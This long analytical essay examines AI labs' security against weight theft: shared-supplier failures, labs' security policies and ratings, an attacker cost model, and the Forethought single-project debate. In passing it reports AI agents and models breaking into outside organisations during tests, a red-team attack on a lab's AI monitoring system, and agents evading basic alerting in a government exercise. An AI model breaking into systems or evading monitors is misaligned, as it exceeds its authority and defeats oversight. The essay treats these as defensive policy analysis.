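An older case shows how much a customer's security can depend on its supplier. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, published its review of an intrusion into Microsoft's email service in summer 2023. The hackers, whom the board linked to China, had a Microsoft signing key, which the company's computers use to confirm that a login is genuine. They used it to read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

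The customers could do little to keep the intruders out, because Microsoft's own systems accepted the forged logins. In the Cornell workshop's terms, this was a trust attack. Two organisations that kept their mail with Microsoft would both have been vulnerable to it, even if they had completely different firewalls, buildings and staff rules.

Unlike most of the other victims, the State Department had paid for more detailed records of who opened its mail and had written its own rule for spotting unusual access. That rule triggered an alert in June 2023, and Microsoft then learned of the wider intrusion. The extra monitoring did not prevent the theft of the department's mail, but it led to the intrusion being stopped for every victim.

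The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing this kind of key in 2021, after doing so manually caused a major outage. Stopping in effect protected the service's availability but left customers' secrets less secure.

The review concerns email and reports no theft of model weights. A forged email login would not give access to weights that a lab kept behind a separate login system. The lab's mail could still contain research secrets, and if the same key also gave access to the servers holding the weights, the lab's other defences might not matter much.

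### When a shared defence causes the outage

Security software can also do the damage itself. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its Falcon program, which watches computers for signs of intruders. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many were at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected machines kept crashing and could not simply download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand.

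The CrowdStrike update involved no attacker and exposed no data, so it could not have leaked model weights. It belongs to the third kind of disaster, in which the labs cannot run their models. The faulty file was only for Windows, so Mac and Linux computers running CrowdStrike's software kept working. The machines that train and run large models mostly use Linux, so a similar accident with a Windows update would more likely stop a lab's office computers than its models.

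A failure in a shared defence has disrupted AI services. In November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude were among the many services that some users couldn't reach during an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters internet traffic. The models themselves were intact. Cloudflare traced the fault to an oversized file in its system for detecting automated visitors.

Services can fail at the same time without a shared cause. Politis' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Hit by Widespread Disruptions* describes problems at all four services at nearly the same time, with no common cause confirmed. The cause may have been a fault in shared infrastructure, or a cascade in which one service failed and its users moved to the others and overloaded them.

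### Why a shared supplier may still be safer

These cases do not show that each lab should find its own supplier for everything. A small lab that wrote its own container software to avoid the Nvidia flaw would probably make its own mistakes, and fewer people would be looking for them. Wiz had good reason to examine Nvidia's toolkit because so many companies used it. Once Wiz had found the flaw, every customer could fix it by installing one update from Nvidia.

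The right choice also depends on what the supplier holds. Replacing five contractors with one that is equally secure has the same effect as replacing five designs with one. A first leak becomes less likely, but the average number of labs affected stays the same. The shared contractor is therefore better if it holds weights and the first theft causes most of the damage.

For research secrets, by contrast, the better arrangement is the one with the lower average risk of theft per lab, provided the labs' secrets are about equally valuable and do not overlap. A shared contractor is worth having if its better security staff halve that risk, but not if it attracts more determined thieves and the risk doubles. If a thief can combine the five labs' methods into something more valuable than their sum, the shared contractor must reduce the risk further to be worth having.

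The risk from a supplier therefore depends heavily on how much it can reach. A company that can only send questions to a model is a much smaller risk than one whose software runs on the machines that hold the weights. With an evaluator or a data contractor, a lab may gain more by restricting access than by switching to a different company. Restricting access is much harder with a chipmaker or a cloud provider, whose products must handle the weights to work.

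### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, as The Next Web reported. Hugging Face runs the best-known public site for sharing AI models and datasets and maintains popular libraries for using them. The purchase would give the dominant supplier of AI chips control of a site and software that the industry also shares.

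It would not bring a thief much closer to the weights of closed models, because the labs do not publish those on Hugging Face. The danger is that a tampered library or dataset downloaded from there could reach many labs at once, much as the malicious versions of LiteLLM reached thousands of companies. This danger existed before the purchase, and the change of owner does not by itself add any flaws.

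A failure at Hugging Face may become more closely connected with one at Nvidia. As long as the companies are unrelated, an attacker who wants to tamper with both Nvidia's chip software and Hugging Face's libraries has to break into each company. If Nvidia combines their staff accounts and software release systems, one break-in might be enough. If it keeps those separate, the added risk should be small, and Nvidia could pay for better protection at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

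The purchase could also affect the labs' choice of chips. Hugging Face's libraries support Google's and Amazon's chips, which compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia may well honour its promise. But if that support worsened over the years, developers would have another reason to use Nvidia's chips, and the clearest difference in the labs' hardware would begin to shrink.

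## How unequal the labs' own defences are

Labs that buy from the same suppliers can still differ greatly in how well they protect themselves. These differences matter most for the first theft. In the earlier example of five unequal labs, the weakest one alone raised the chance of a theft from 33 to about 60 percent. It is much harder to say how unequal the real labs are, because they write most of the evidence themselves and have good reasons to keep the details secret.

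### What the labs say they can stop

Most frontier labs publish a document explaining which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and how they will respond. The table compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said about security. It draws on the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, OpenAI's announcements of August and September, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Some entries for OpenAI and DeepMind come from a comparison by AI Lab Watch, a blog about the labs' safety commitments. The comparison predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026, so those entries may be out of date.

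| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers it claims to stop | Cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | Names none | Those of RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model |
| Attackers it excludes | Sophisticated insiders; states with new chains of zero-days | Names none | Top state operations, by implication, since it plans nothing above SL4 |
| Trigger for stronger protection | Models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research | "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability | Set levels of ability, the highest when AI does nearly all AI research |
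| Who checks | Its chief executive and a responsible officer, who report to the board and a trust | An internal advisory group that the leadership can overrule | No clear body with the power to stop a release |

Everything in the table is a company's own claim or promise, and Anthropic's are the most specific. It calls its current protections ASL-3, its own label, which does not correspond to RAND's SL3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page company document, Anthropic lists ten controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave, approval by two people for access to the weights, and a fresh login every hour for the most privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic also concedes that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or a state that attacks with new chains of zero-days.

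The exclusion of insiders is more controversial. Anthropic at first excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025, the month it published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger it had in mind requires many people to have an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one by bypassing the model's safeguards than by theft. The blog AI Lab Watch suspects the real reason is that Anthropic could not meet the older standard. It adds that the exclusion probably covers many employees, and that an outsider who hacks one of them gets the same opportunities. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for amateurs who want help with a weapon, but much less convincing for a state that wants the weights for itself, because the state needs only one copy.

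Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could stand in for the few specialists able to design new biological weapons, it recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with SL4, but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification for making fewer promises of its own is that it would fall behind if it slowed down to protect its models and its rivals did not.

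OpenAI last tightened its security after a test result led it to announce, on 7 August 2026, that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company promised isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights, and said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

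Such a trigger may come too late for the most expensive protections. AI Lab Watch estimates that a lab would need about two years to prepare for SL5, and that spending more would hardly shorten that time. A lab that waits for a worrying test result can encrypt more files and cut off some network connections within weeks, but it cannot build an isolated data centre that quickly.

The promises of all three labs also depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI admits this publicly and stays more protective than that developer. DeepMind describes its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry and may not adopt them if others don't. Labs could therefore weaken their defences together even if they share no software flaw or supplier.

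Something like this has happened with promises to stop development. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. But a lab can drop such a pledge and still improve its security, as Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are doing.

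### Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

Less is known about the other labs. The Future of Life Institute says Meta's framework is more detailed than before, but recommends that the company set measurable thresholds and a way to audit them. Elon Musk's company xAI has also published a framework, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about release, so crossing a threshold does not commit the company to anything.

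DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, the Chinese companies in the index, have published no full safety framework. The institute attributes the grades of Alibaba and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices. It does credit Z.ai with some measures against threats from models in internal use, and Alibaba with dividing safety work between its model developers and the company's security team.

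The lack of a security plan matters less than it seems to for some of these companies, because a lab that publishes its weights loses nothing if someone steals them. Comparisons of how well labs guard their weights don't apply to such labs. Z.ai's GLM 5.3, for example, is free to download. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* rates it as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If this were right, a thief would gain little by stealing Mythos 5. Labs with open models may still have unreleased models and research secrets to protect, and somebody could still sabotage their training.

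### How much outsiders have checked

Outsiders have tested few of the measures described above. The best example is a three-week exercise in February and March 2026, in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI models. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed only some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. There seems to be no comparable public test of how well any lab protects its weights.

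A protection that a lab has announced may not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run for the roughly 50,000 outside contractors who rate Claude's answers. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

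These filters have nothing to do with theft, but the mistake was an ordinary configuration error that could also happen to a control on the weights. Outsiders know about it only because Anthropic disclosed it, and a lab that made the same mistake and said nothing would look better to them.

Anthropic's policy leaves much of the checking to Anthropic itself. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its protections work. It must get an outside review of a whole risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust that oversees the company can also ask for a review, but had not done so for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought the trust should at least ask for one next time.

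The public version of that report leaves out Anthropic's caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify the six. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents readers from telling a strong control from a weak one. Members of Congress have also had trouble getting full information. After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered whether those were the only such incidents.

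The secrecy also hurts honest labs. AI Lab Watch points out that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners.

### What the independent ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most systematic comparison of the labs. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, came from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale from 0 to 4.3.

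| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
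| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | No |

These grades are weak evidence of how well a lab is protected against theft. None of the 37 indicators has weight security in its name, and several concern other matters, such as watermarks, whistleblowing and military contracts. The four companies that did not answer the questionnaire have the four lowest scores, and answering it is one of the indicators. A secretive lab with excellent security could therefore score badly. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed.

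The top three have kept their order. Fortune (2025) reported the same three leaders in the previous edition, when five of eight companies had answered the questions. Lower down, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in about half a year while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The relative strength of their actual defences seems unlikely to have changed so quickly. The index is fair evidence of how openly a lab plans for danger, and perhaps some evidence that a lab that plans carefully also guards its weights carefully.

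Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a more direct estimate in her talk *Security*. She thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some labs were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nothing public confirms it. She named no labs, and the talk is now more than a year old. But she works with people from across the industry and was addressing protection against theft directly, so her estimate is probably a better guide to that protection than the index is.

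If she was right, the labs were very unequal against some attackers and nearly equal against others. By RAND's definitions, SL3 should stop operations with a hundred times the budget of those SL2 should stop. A criminal group with a million dollars could rob a lab at SL2 but should fail against one at SL3, while a leading state agency could probably rob either. Giving every lab the defences of today's best would then help a great deal against criminals, but much less against the attackers who worry people most.

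### Why some labs are better protected than others

A strong security design takes about as much work to develop for one lab as for five. Suppose it takes 200 specialist-years to develop and each lab needs another 40 to install it. Five labs that share the design need 400 specialist-years, while five that work separately need 1,200. If only 400 are available and the labs divide them equally, each has 80, a third of what it needs to work alone. A rich lab might still manage alone, but the poorer ones would have to accept a weaker design.

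These numbers are invented, because no frontier lab seems to publish its security budget. The nearest public figure is the size of the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart describes as about 40 people from across the industry who hoped to make SL5 possible for American labs within three years. That covers only the preparation, and each lab would still have to install and run the result. Thiergart thinks that a lab can reach SL4 by itself but that SL5 requires the industry and the government to work together.

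Anthropic's experience suggests that specialists are in short supply. It planned a mock research environment under extreme security to find out how much work people could still do there. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September because it wanted the same resources for general security improvements. By October it had working prototypes, but it had put off the accompanying physical security in favour of other work. If a lab of Anthropic's size has to choose between such projects, smaller labs presumably have to give up more.

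Hiring people from governments, which have guarded secrets for much longer, solves only part of the problem. Thiergart argues that governments' usual methods do not suit AI labs. Many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, few engineers want to move to the desert to live beside a data centre, and security clearances take too long. Dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would also make research far too slow.

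The same control also burdens some labs more than others. If every experiment on a new model needed a second person's approval, a company that mostly serves finished models to customers would hardly notice, but one whose lead depends on trying hundreds of ideas a week could lose a good part of it. After early discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

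Competition makes this worse. AI Lab Watch expects that a lab would become less competitive if it alone adopted SL5, and infers that no lab will do so without an agreement. A lab also has less reason to invest because it pays for all of its defences, while the public benefits little from them if a thief can steal a similar model from another lab.

The quality of defences can vary as much within a lab as between labs. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it rents computers from more providers, some of them less experienced in security than others. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is now building its own. A lab with excellent engineers and a poorly secured new data centre may be less secure than a mediocre lab that keeps everything in one place.

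### What separate labs can learn from each other

All of this seems to favour a common design, since it would spread the fixed cost and bring the weakest labs up to the standard of the best. But somebody has to find out which design is best, and separate labs can do that by trying different methods and copying the ones that work better. If there were only one design, its engineers might defend a mediocre choice for years because nobody had shown them a better one.

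Anthropic has promised to learn in this way. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's protection is significantly better than its own, and it could match that protection at a similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so. It will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. The promise is reasonable, but labs keep so much secret that Anthropic may rarely get the evidence it requires.

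No lab is publicly confirmed to have adopted another's method of guarding weights. Anthropic came closest to making this possible in October 2024, when it published a list of planned controls that it hoped other organisations would find useful. The list included planting fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweeping Anthropic's premises for hidden devices. But RAND had recommended similar sweeps a few months earlier, so a rival that now searches its offices may have got the idea from RAND.

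Labs have imitated one another's documents. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have policies too. But the Future of Life Institute links the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, so imitation is only part of the explanation.

In the clearest example of learning between labs, Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A sole lab would have had no rival's accident to prompt such a search. Having a rival helped because the labs were doing similar work, not because their defences were different, and it depended on OpenAI's decision to disclose.

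Labs could learn much less by waiting to see who suffers a theft. Suppose one lab's design carries a 2 percent risk of theft each year and another's 10 percent. The chance that neither lab loses its weights is about 88 percent in a given year (0.98 × 0.90) and about 53 percent over five years. If neither does, their records look identical, although one design is five times as risky as the other. Undetected thefts would make the records even less informative.

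Deliberately attacking the defences is a much quicker way to compare them, and one organisation can arrange this alone. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared the results with the best attacks that people had submitted for rewards. The system did at least as well in all 24 comparisons and better in 23, and it took a day or two, while people had taken weeks or months. A national project with a single design could have rival teams attack it in the same way.

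Such a project would find it harder to learn which other security measures are practical. If its engineers decided that requiring two people to approve access to the weights would cripple research, nobody could point to another lab that had done this and continued its research. Anthropic's rivals can hardly claim this, because Anthropic says it already uses this control.

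## Whether many designs slow an attacker or give more ways in

A thief who wants a frontier model must first find a way through a security design, perhaps by discovering a zero-day in a hypervisor and writing a program that exploits it. He must then use it on a particular lab, which means getting his program onto the right machine and copying terabytes of weights before anyone stops him. Suppose finding a way through takes effort *F* and using it on one lab takes effort *m*. He spends *F* only once if the labs share a design, but once per lab if their designs differ.

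### The cost of one lab and the cost of all five

Suppose that *F* is 10 and *m* is 1, measured in money, months of expert work or anything else the attacker is short of. Under a common design, he spends 11 on the first lab and 1 on each of the others. Under five equally good but unrelated designs, he spends 11 on every lab. In the last row of the table, the average *F* is still 10, but some designs are much harder to break than others.

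| Arrangement | Cheapest single lab | All five labs |
|---|---|---|
| One common design, *F* = 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Five different designs, each with *F* = 10 | 11 | 55 |
| Five different designs, with *F* = 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 | 5 | 55 |

Different designs make it nearly four times as expensive to steal from every lab. They do nothing to stop a thief who would settle for any one lab, and if the designs are unequal, he can steal from the weakest for less than half the price. This weakens the case for diversity, because most thieves need only one model if the labs' models are about equally capable. An attacker who wants all five is more likely to be a state collecting research secrets or preparing to shut down every lab in a crisis.

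The thief gets the lower price only if he knows which lab is weakest. If he picks one at random, he pays 11 on average, the same as under a common design of average quality. If he can scout each lab for 0.5, scouting all five costs 2.5 and robbing the weakest costs 5, for a total of 7.5. Keeping their defences secret therefore gives the labs some protection, although gossip from engineers who have changed jobs may be enough to undo it.

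The difference between 15 and 55 matters only for attackers who can afford the first but not the second. If one unit were $1 million, an operation at RAND's SL4 level, with a budget of up to $10 million, could not afford to rob any lab with an *F* of 10. It could afford to rob either of the two weakest labs in the last row, but not both. An SL5 operation with $1 billion could pay 55 as easily as 15, but it may be short of other resources, such as zero-days. An agency with only two usable zero-days, each of which works on one design, could rob two labs if all the labs had different designs, or all five if they shared one.

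The advantage of different designs also depends on *m*. If using a method takes as much work as finding it, so that both are 10, robbing all five labs takes 60 units of work under a common design and 100 under different ones. The gap is much smaller in proportion, because most of the work has to be repeated at each lab even when the design is shared. Bribery is an extreme case, since an engineer who takes a bribe at one lab is little help at another.

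### When work on one design helps with the next

The figure of 55 holds only if a thief who has broken one design starts from nothing on the next. In practice he keeps his team, his tools for moving data out unnoticed and his knowledge of how AI companies store their models. If a share *s* of the work carries over, the work needed to break each later design falls to 10 × (1 − *s*), and the total for robbing all five labs falls to 55 − 40*s*. With half the work carried over, the total is 35. With nine-tenths it is 19, not much more than under a common design.

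Nobody has measured *s* for AI labs. In the programming experiments, the overlap between separately written programs was only 2 to 15 percent, which would leave the total between 49 and 54. But those figures count the same inputs on which two programs failed, and a thief can carry over much of what he learned without finding the same flaw twice, because he knows where to look. Different hardware probably reduces this carry-over more than most other differences do, since experience with Nvidia's chip software is of limited use against Google's TPUs.

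Carry-over hardly affects the first theft. Breaking into the first lab still takes 11 units of effort, or 5 if the thief can find the weakest lab. As *s* rises, different designs lose most of their advantage against an attacker who wants to steal from every lab, but they remain a disadvantage against one who is satisfied with any single lab.

### More attackers and more defenders

A common design also makes an attacker willing to spend more. Suppose five labs each have research secrets worth 8 to a state. If their designs differ, robbing each lab costs 11, so the state leaves them alone. If they share a design, the state can rob all five for 15 and get secrets worth 40. Sharing a design makes theft profitable even though the first robbery still costs 11.

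This depends on how much the later thefts are worth. If the state wants weights instead, the first model might be worth 8 to it and each of the other four only 1. All five are then worth 12, less than the 15 it would cost to steal them even under a common design. The worry that a common design will attract heavier attacks is therefore much better founded for research secrets and sabotage than for weights. The worry also applies if a broker finds the flaw, because he can sell the same method to several buyers who want to attack different labs.

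Defenders can concentrate their efforts too. If five labs pool their best engineers and raise the common design's *F* from 10 to 30, robbing one lab costs a thief 31 and robbing all five costs 35. The first theft then costs nearly three times as much as it would under separate designs, but robbing all five still costs well below the 55 it would under separate designs. The common design would need an *F* of 50 to match that total. To protect secrets worth 8 at each lab, the pooled engineers would need to raise *F* above 35, whereas a lab with its own design needs only an *F* above 7.

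It is unclear whether five times as many engineers can make a design five times as hard to break. Some of the work, such as building special hardware, is beyond any lab working alone, so pooling engineers could make the design more than five times as hard to break. But once the obvious flaws are gone, each additional engineer probably finds fewer new ones. If *F* grew only with the square root of the effort, it would rise to about 22, and it would take a thief about 23 to break into one lab and 27 to break into all of them.

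### When one lab notices the intruder

A thief who uses the same method at all five labs may be noticed at the first or second. If the labs share a design and share what they learn, that lab can describe the flaw to the others, who can all close it in the same way.

Let *d* be the chance, after each of the first four thefts, that the victim discovers the method and the remaining labs close the flaw before the next theft. If that happens, the thief has to find another way in, at a cost of 10. His expected cost of robbing all five labs under a common design is therefore 15 + 40*d*. If the labs always discover the method and close the flaw in time, the cost is 55, the same as with five different designs. If they do so half the time, it is 35. Good detection and quick repairs can give a common design much of the protection against total failure that people expect from diversity, though they come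 too late for the first victim, which has already lost its weights.

The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service shows the benefit, since the State Department's alert led to the end of the intrusion for all the victims. But the hackers were already reading mail at other organisations by then. A thief who expects the labs to warn each other will try to steal from all of them at once. This takes a bigger team and more preparation, and five simultaneous intrusions give the defenders more chances to notice something, but it could bring *d* close to zero.

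The labs would also have to warn each other faster than they did in 2026. After Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, the news took five days to reach OpenAI through the evaluator they shared. Those companies had no reason to expect a theft. A warning is less useful when labs have different designs, but a lab can still learn from it who is attacking and what they want, even if it can't use the particular repair.

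### Forethought on a single Western project

The fullest published analysis of this kind concerns merging the labs rather than giving them a common design. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote it for the research organisation Forethought in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. They asked whether the West should have only one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can across most kinds of work. They describe their analysis as a rough research note, and it covers security, racing and the concentration of power.

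They expect a single project to be more secure, all else equal, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more to spend than any one of several smaller projects, and it would probably work closely enough with the US government to use the government's best protections.

They then give reasons why other things might change. A single project might provoke more serious attacks sooner, leaving it less time to prepare. Merging would remove the entry points that come from each project having its own security system, but other entry points grow with the number of people and buildings, and a very large single project could have more of those than all the labs it replaced. Several projects might also become more secure without merging, because the government could supply or require strong security for all of them and research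 could make it cheaper. Hadshar and Davidson think companies would have a powerful financial motive to meet even very strict requirements, though they add that auditors might struggle to check compliance.

They conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that others would want them more, and that it is unclear which effect is bigger. They are somewhat more confident that a merger would keep weights away from ordinary thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong reason to keep trying. Their best guess is that a merger would be bad overall, because of the concentration of power rather than security. They acknowledge that security could make this guess wrong, since a single project might reach an adequate standard when several could not.

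The cost model suggests that the merger itself would matter less than its effect on *F* and on the attacker's motives. Robbing a single project with an *F* of 10 costs 11, and robbing five labs with the same design costs 15, so the merger saves the attacker only the cost of reusing his method on four more labs. Most of the benefit that Hadshar and Davidson see comes from better funding and government help, which the labs could in principle get without merging.

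### What the critics said

Readers raised several objections to the security argument in the online discussion of the Forethought note. One thought it had missed how much labs vary. He argued that a government project would care about security at least as much as the average company, while the worst companies would be easier to steal from. In his hypothetical example, a single project has a 50 percent chance of theft. With three projects, attackers would have to divide their effort, so each project's chance would fall to 33 percent, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to 70 percent.

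This is a good objection, but the number comes from giving the thief three independent attempts, not from variation, since the three projects in the example are equally secure. If their risks were 10, 30 and 60 percent instead, with nearly the same average, the chance of a theft would rise only to 75 percent. The example also assumes three different designs. If all three projects had the same design and failed together, attackers would not need to divide their effort, and the chance would presumably go back to about 50 percent. For the chance of at least one theft to be as low as with the single project, three independent projects would each need a risk below 21 percent. The commenter also assumed that the projects were similarly capable, though he thought this was a bad assumption.

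Another reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that they have more people who could leak secrets or spy. One of the note's two writers replied that each project only has to be secure enough for the danger it faces, even if a single project would be more secure. The writer expected the US government to be able to provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to between two and five projects. If that is right, even the weakest project would be secure enough, and the objection is much weaker. But this is a guess from someone who claims no expertise in security, and RAND's view in 2024 was that nobody could yet reach SL5.

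The two sides also disagreed about size. A critic said that for a fixed total of staff and money, a single project has fewer entry points, because its engineers check one set of software libraries instead of three. The other side replied that the total would not stay fixed. Three labs might have 100 employees each, while a national effort to beat China might employ 1,000. If one employee in 1,000 would sell the weights, the chance of having at least one such person is 26 percent with 300 employees and 63 percent with 1,000. This argument is much stronger for buildings and office networks than for the weights, because a project with 1,000 employees can restrict access to the weights to 30 of them.

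Another criticism was that the note compared projects at the same date instead of at the same level of ability. A merged project might have a better model in any given year, so more people would want to steal it. But the critic argued that when the models are equally good, the reason to steal is the same and the single project is better guarded. One of the writers answered that if the United States put everything into one project, China would conclude that AGI was decisive and would try harder to steal even an equally good model. The critic found this plausible but did not think it counted as an "incentive", and the note now uses the word "motivation" instead.

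That answer is less of a problem for a common security design than for a merger. Five companies can agree on how to guard their data centres without announcing a national race. A design that the government built and paid for might look more like such an announcement, especially if officials defended its cost by pointing to China.

The last dispute was over whether early attacks matter much. A reader doubted that they do, since the models a thief could steal early are not yet very dangerous. The reply was that strong security might not be ready when the models do become dangerous. An intruder who gets into a lab's network while the models are harmless can also stay there undetected until the next model arrives, and he will already be inside the stronger defences the lab builds in the meantime.

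### When flaws become cheap to find

AI models can now find and use software flaws, which changes the costs for both attackers and defenders. If they cut the cost of finding a way in to a tenth while the cost of using it stays the same, *F* falls from 10 to 1. Robbing one lab then costs 2, and robbing all five costs 6 under a common design or 10 under different ones. Diversity therefore adds only 4 units to the cost of robbing all five, down from 40.

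The relative advantage of different designs shrinks only if *m* falls by a smaller factor than *F*. If both fall tenfold, the totals are 1.5 and 5.5, and different designs still cost nearly four times as much to defeat. Some parts of *m* are likely to stay expensive, such as bribing an engineer or placing a device in a building. But AI can also explore a particular network and move through it, which is most of the local work in a remote attack.

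AI probably also makes more of an attacker's work carry over from one lab to the next. A program that has learned nothing about a second lab's design can still read its code and try thousands of ideas, and its owner doesn't need to hire new specialists for each kind of system. The first theft may also make the others easier. Suppose that a thief robs one lab, removes the stolen model's safeguards and uses it to halve the cost of getting through the remaining four designs. With equal designs, the total falls from 55 to 35. With the unequal labs, it falls to 32 if he starts with the weakest. The stolen model would not help an attacker who already had one as good, but this possibility gives even somebody who mainly wants to prevent total failure a reason to worry about the weakest lab.

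Defenders have the same tools. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them, to the benefit of every Firefox user. Likewise, if all five labs shared a security design, a flaw that one lab found and fixed would be gone from all of them, whereas with five designs somebody would have to search each one.

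Suppose that defenders use AI to remove the easiest flaws first. Pooled engineers with one design might make the remaining flaws five times as hard to find, bringing *F* back from 1 to 5, while separate teams only double the difficulty, to 2. Under the common design, a thief would then need 6 units of effort to rob one lab and 10 to rob all of them. Under separate designs, the figures would be 3 and 15. These numbers are invented, but they show the same pattern as before AI, with the better-built common design stronger against a first theft and weaker against the loss of everything.

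An exercise by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of what it costs to find a way in. In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described a two-week search for wrong settings in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. The AI agents began with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a five-step way to do this for less than £150 in fees. The engineers could follow the path but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the flaws.

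Five different designs would not delay a thief who could find such a path at each of five labs for £150, since the total would be only £750. But robbing a lab would cost more than £150, because the agents started inside the platform, the figure leaves out the salaries of the people who set up the exercise, and AISI does not claim to be a model of SL5. The result is better evidence about what happens after an attacker takes over an employee's account, which is how security researchers got into OpenAI's code repository.

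Staff time was the defenders' largest expense. Asking a model to read the source code took little preparation and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and only experienced engineers who knew the platform could tell which were real. AISI found that this method used the most human time. Five labs with different designs would each need such engineers, who are the hardest specialists to hire, so using models to search for flaws removes only part of the extra work of defending several designs.

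The exercise is also relevant to *d*, the chance of stopping a thief before they reach the next lab. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the agents did, while a more advanced one flagged some of their behaviour, including repeated attempts to use other people's credentials. If every lab bought the basic system, a thief could exploit a flaw in the common design for a long time.

How labs use a model may matter more than which model they have. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of trials by government defenders, found that many models at or near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code when given narrow tasks in a well-organised process. This should help a lab whose own model is not the best, but it should also help attackers, who can build the same kind of process around a model that anyone can download.

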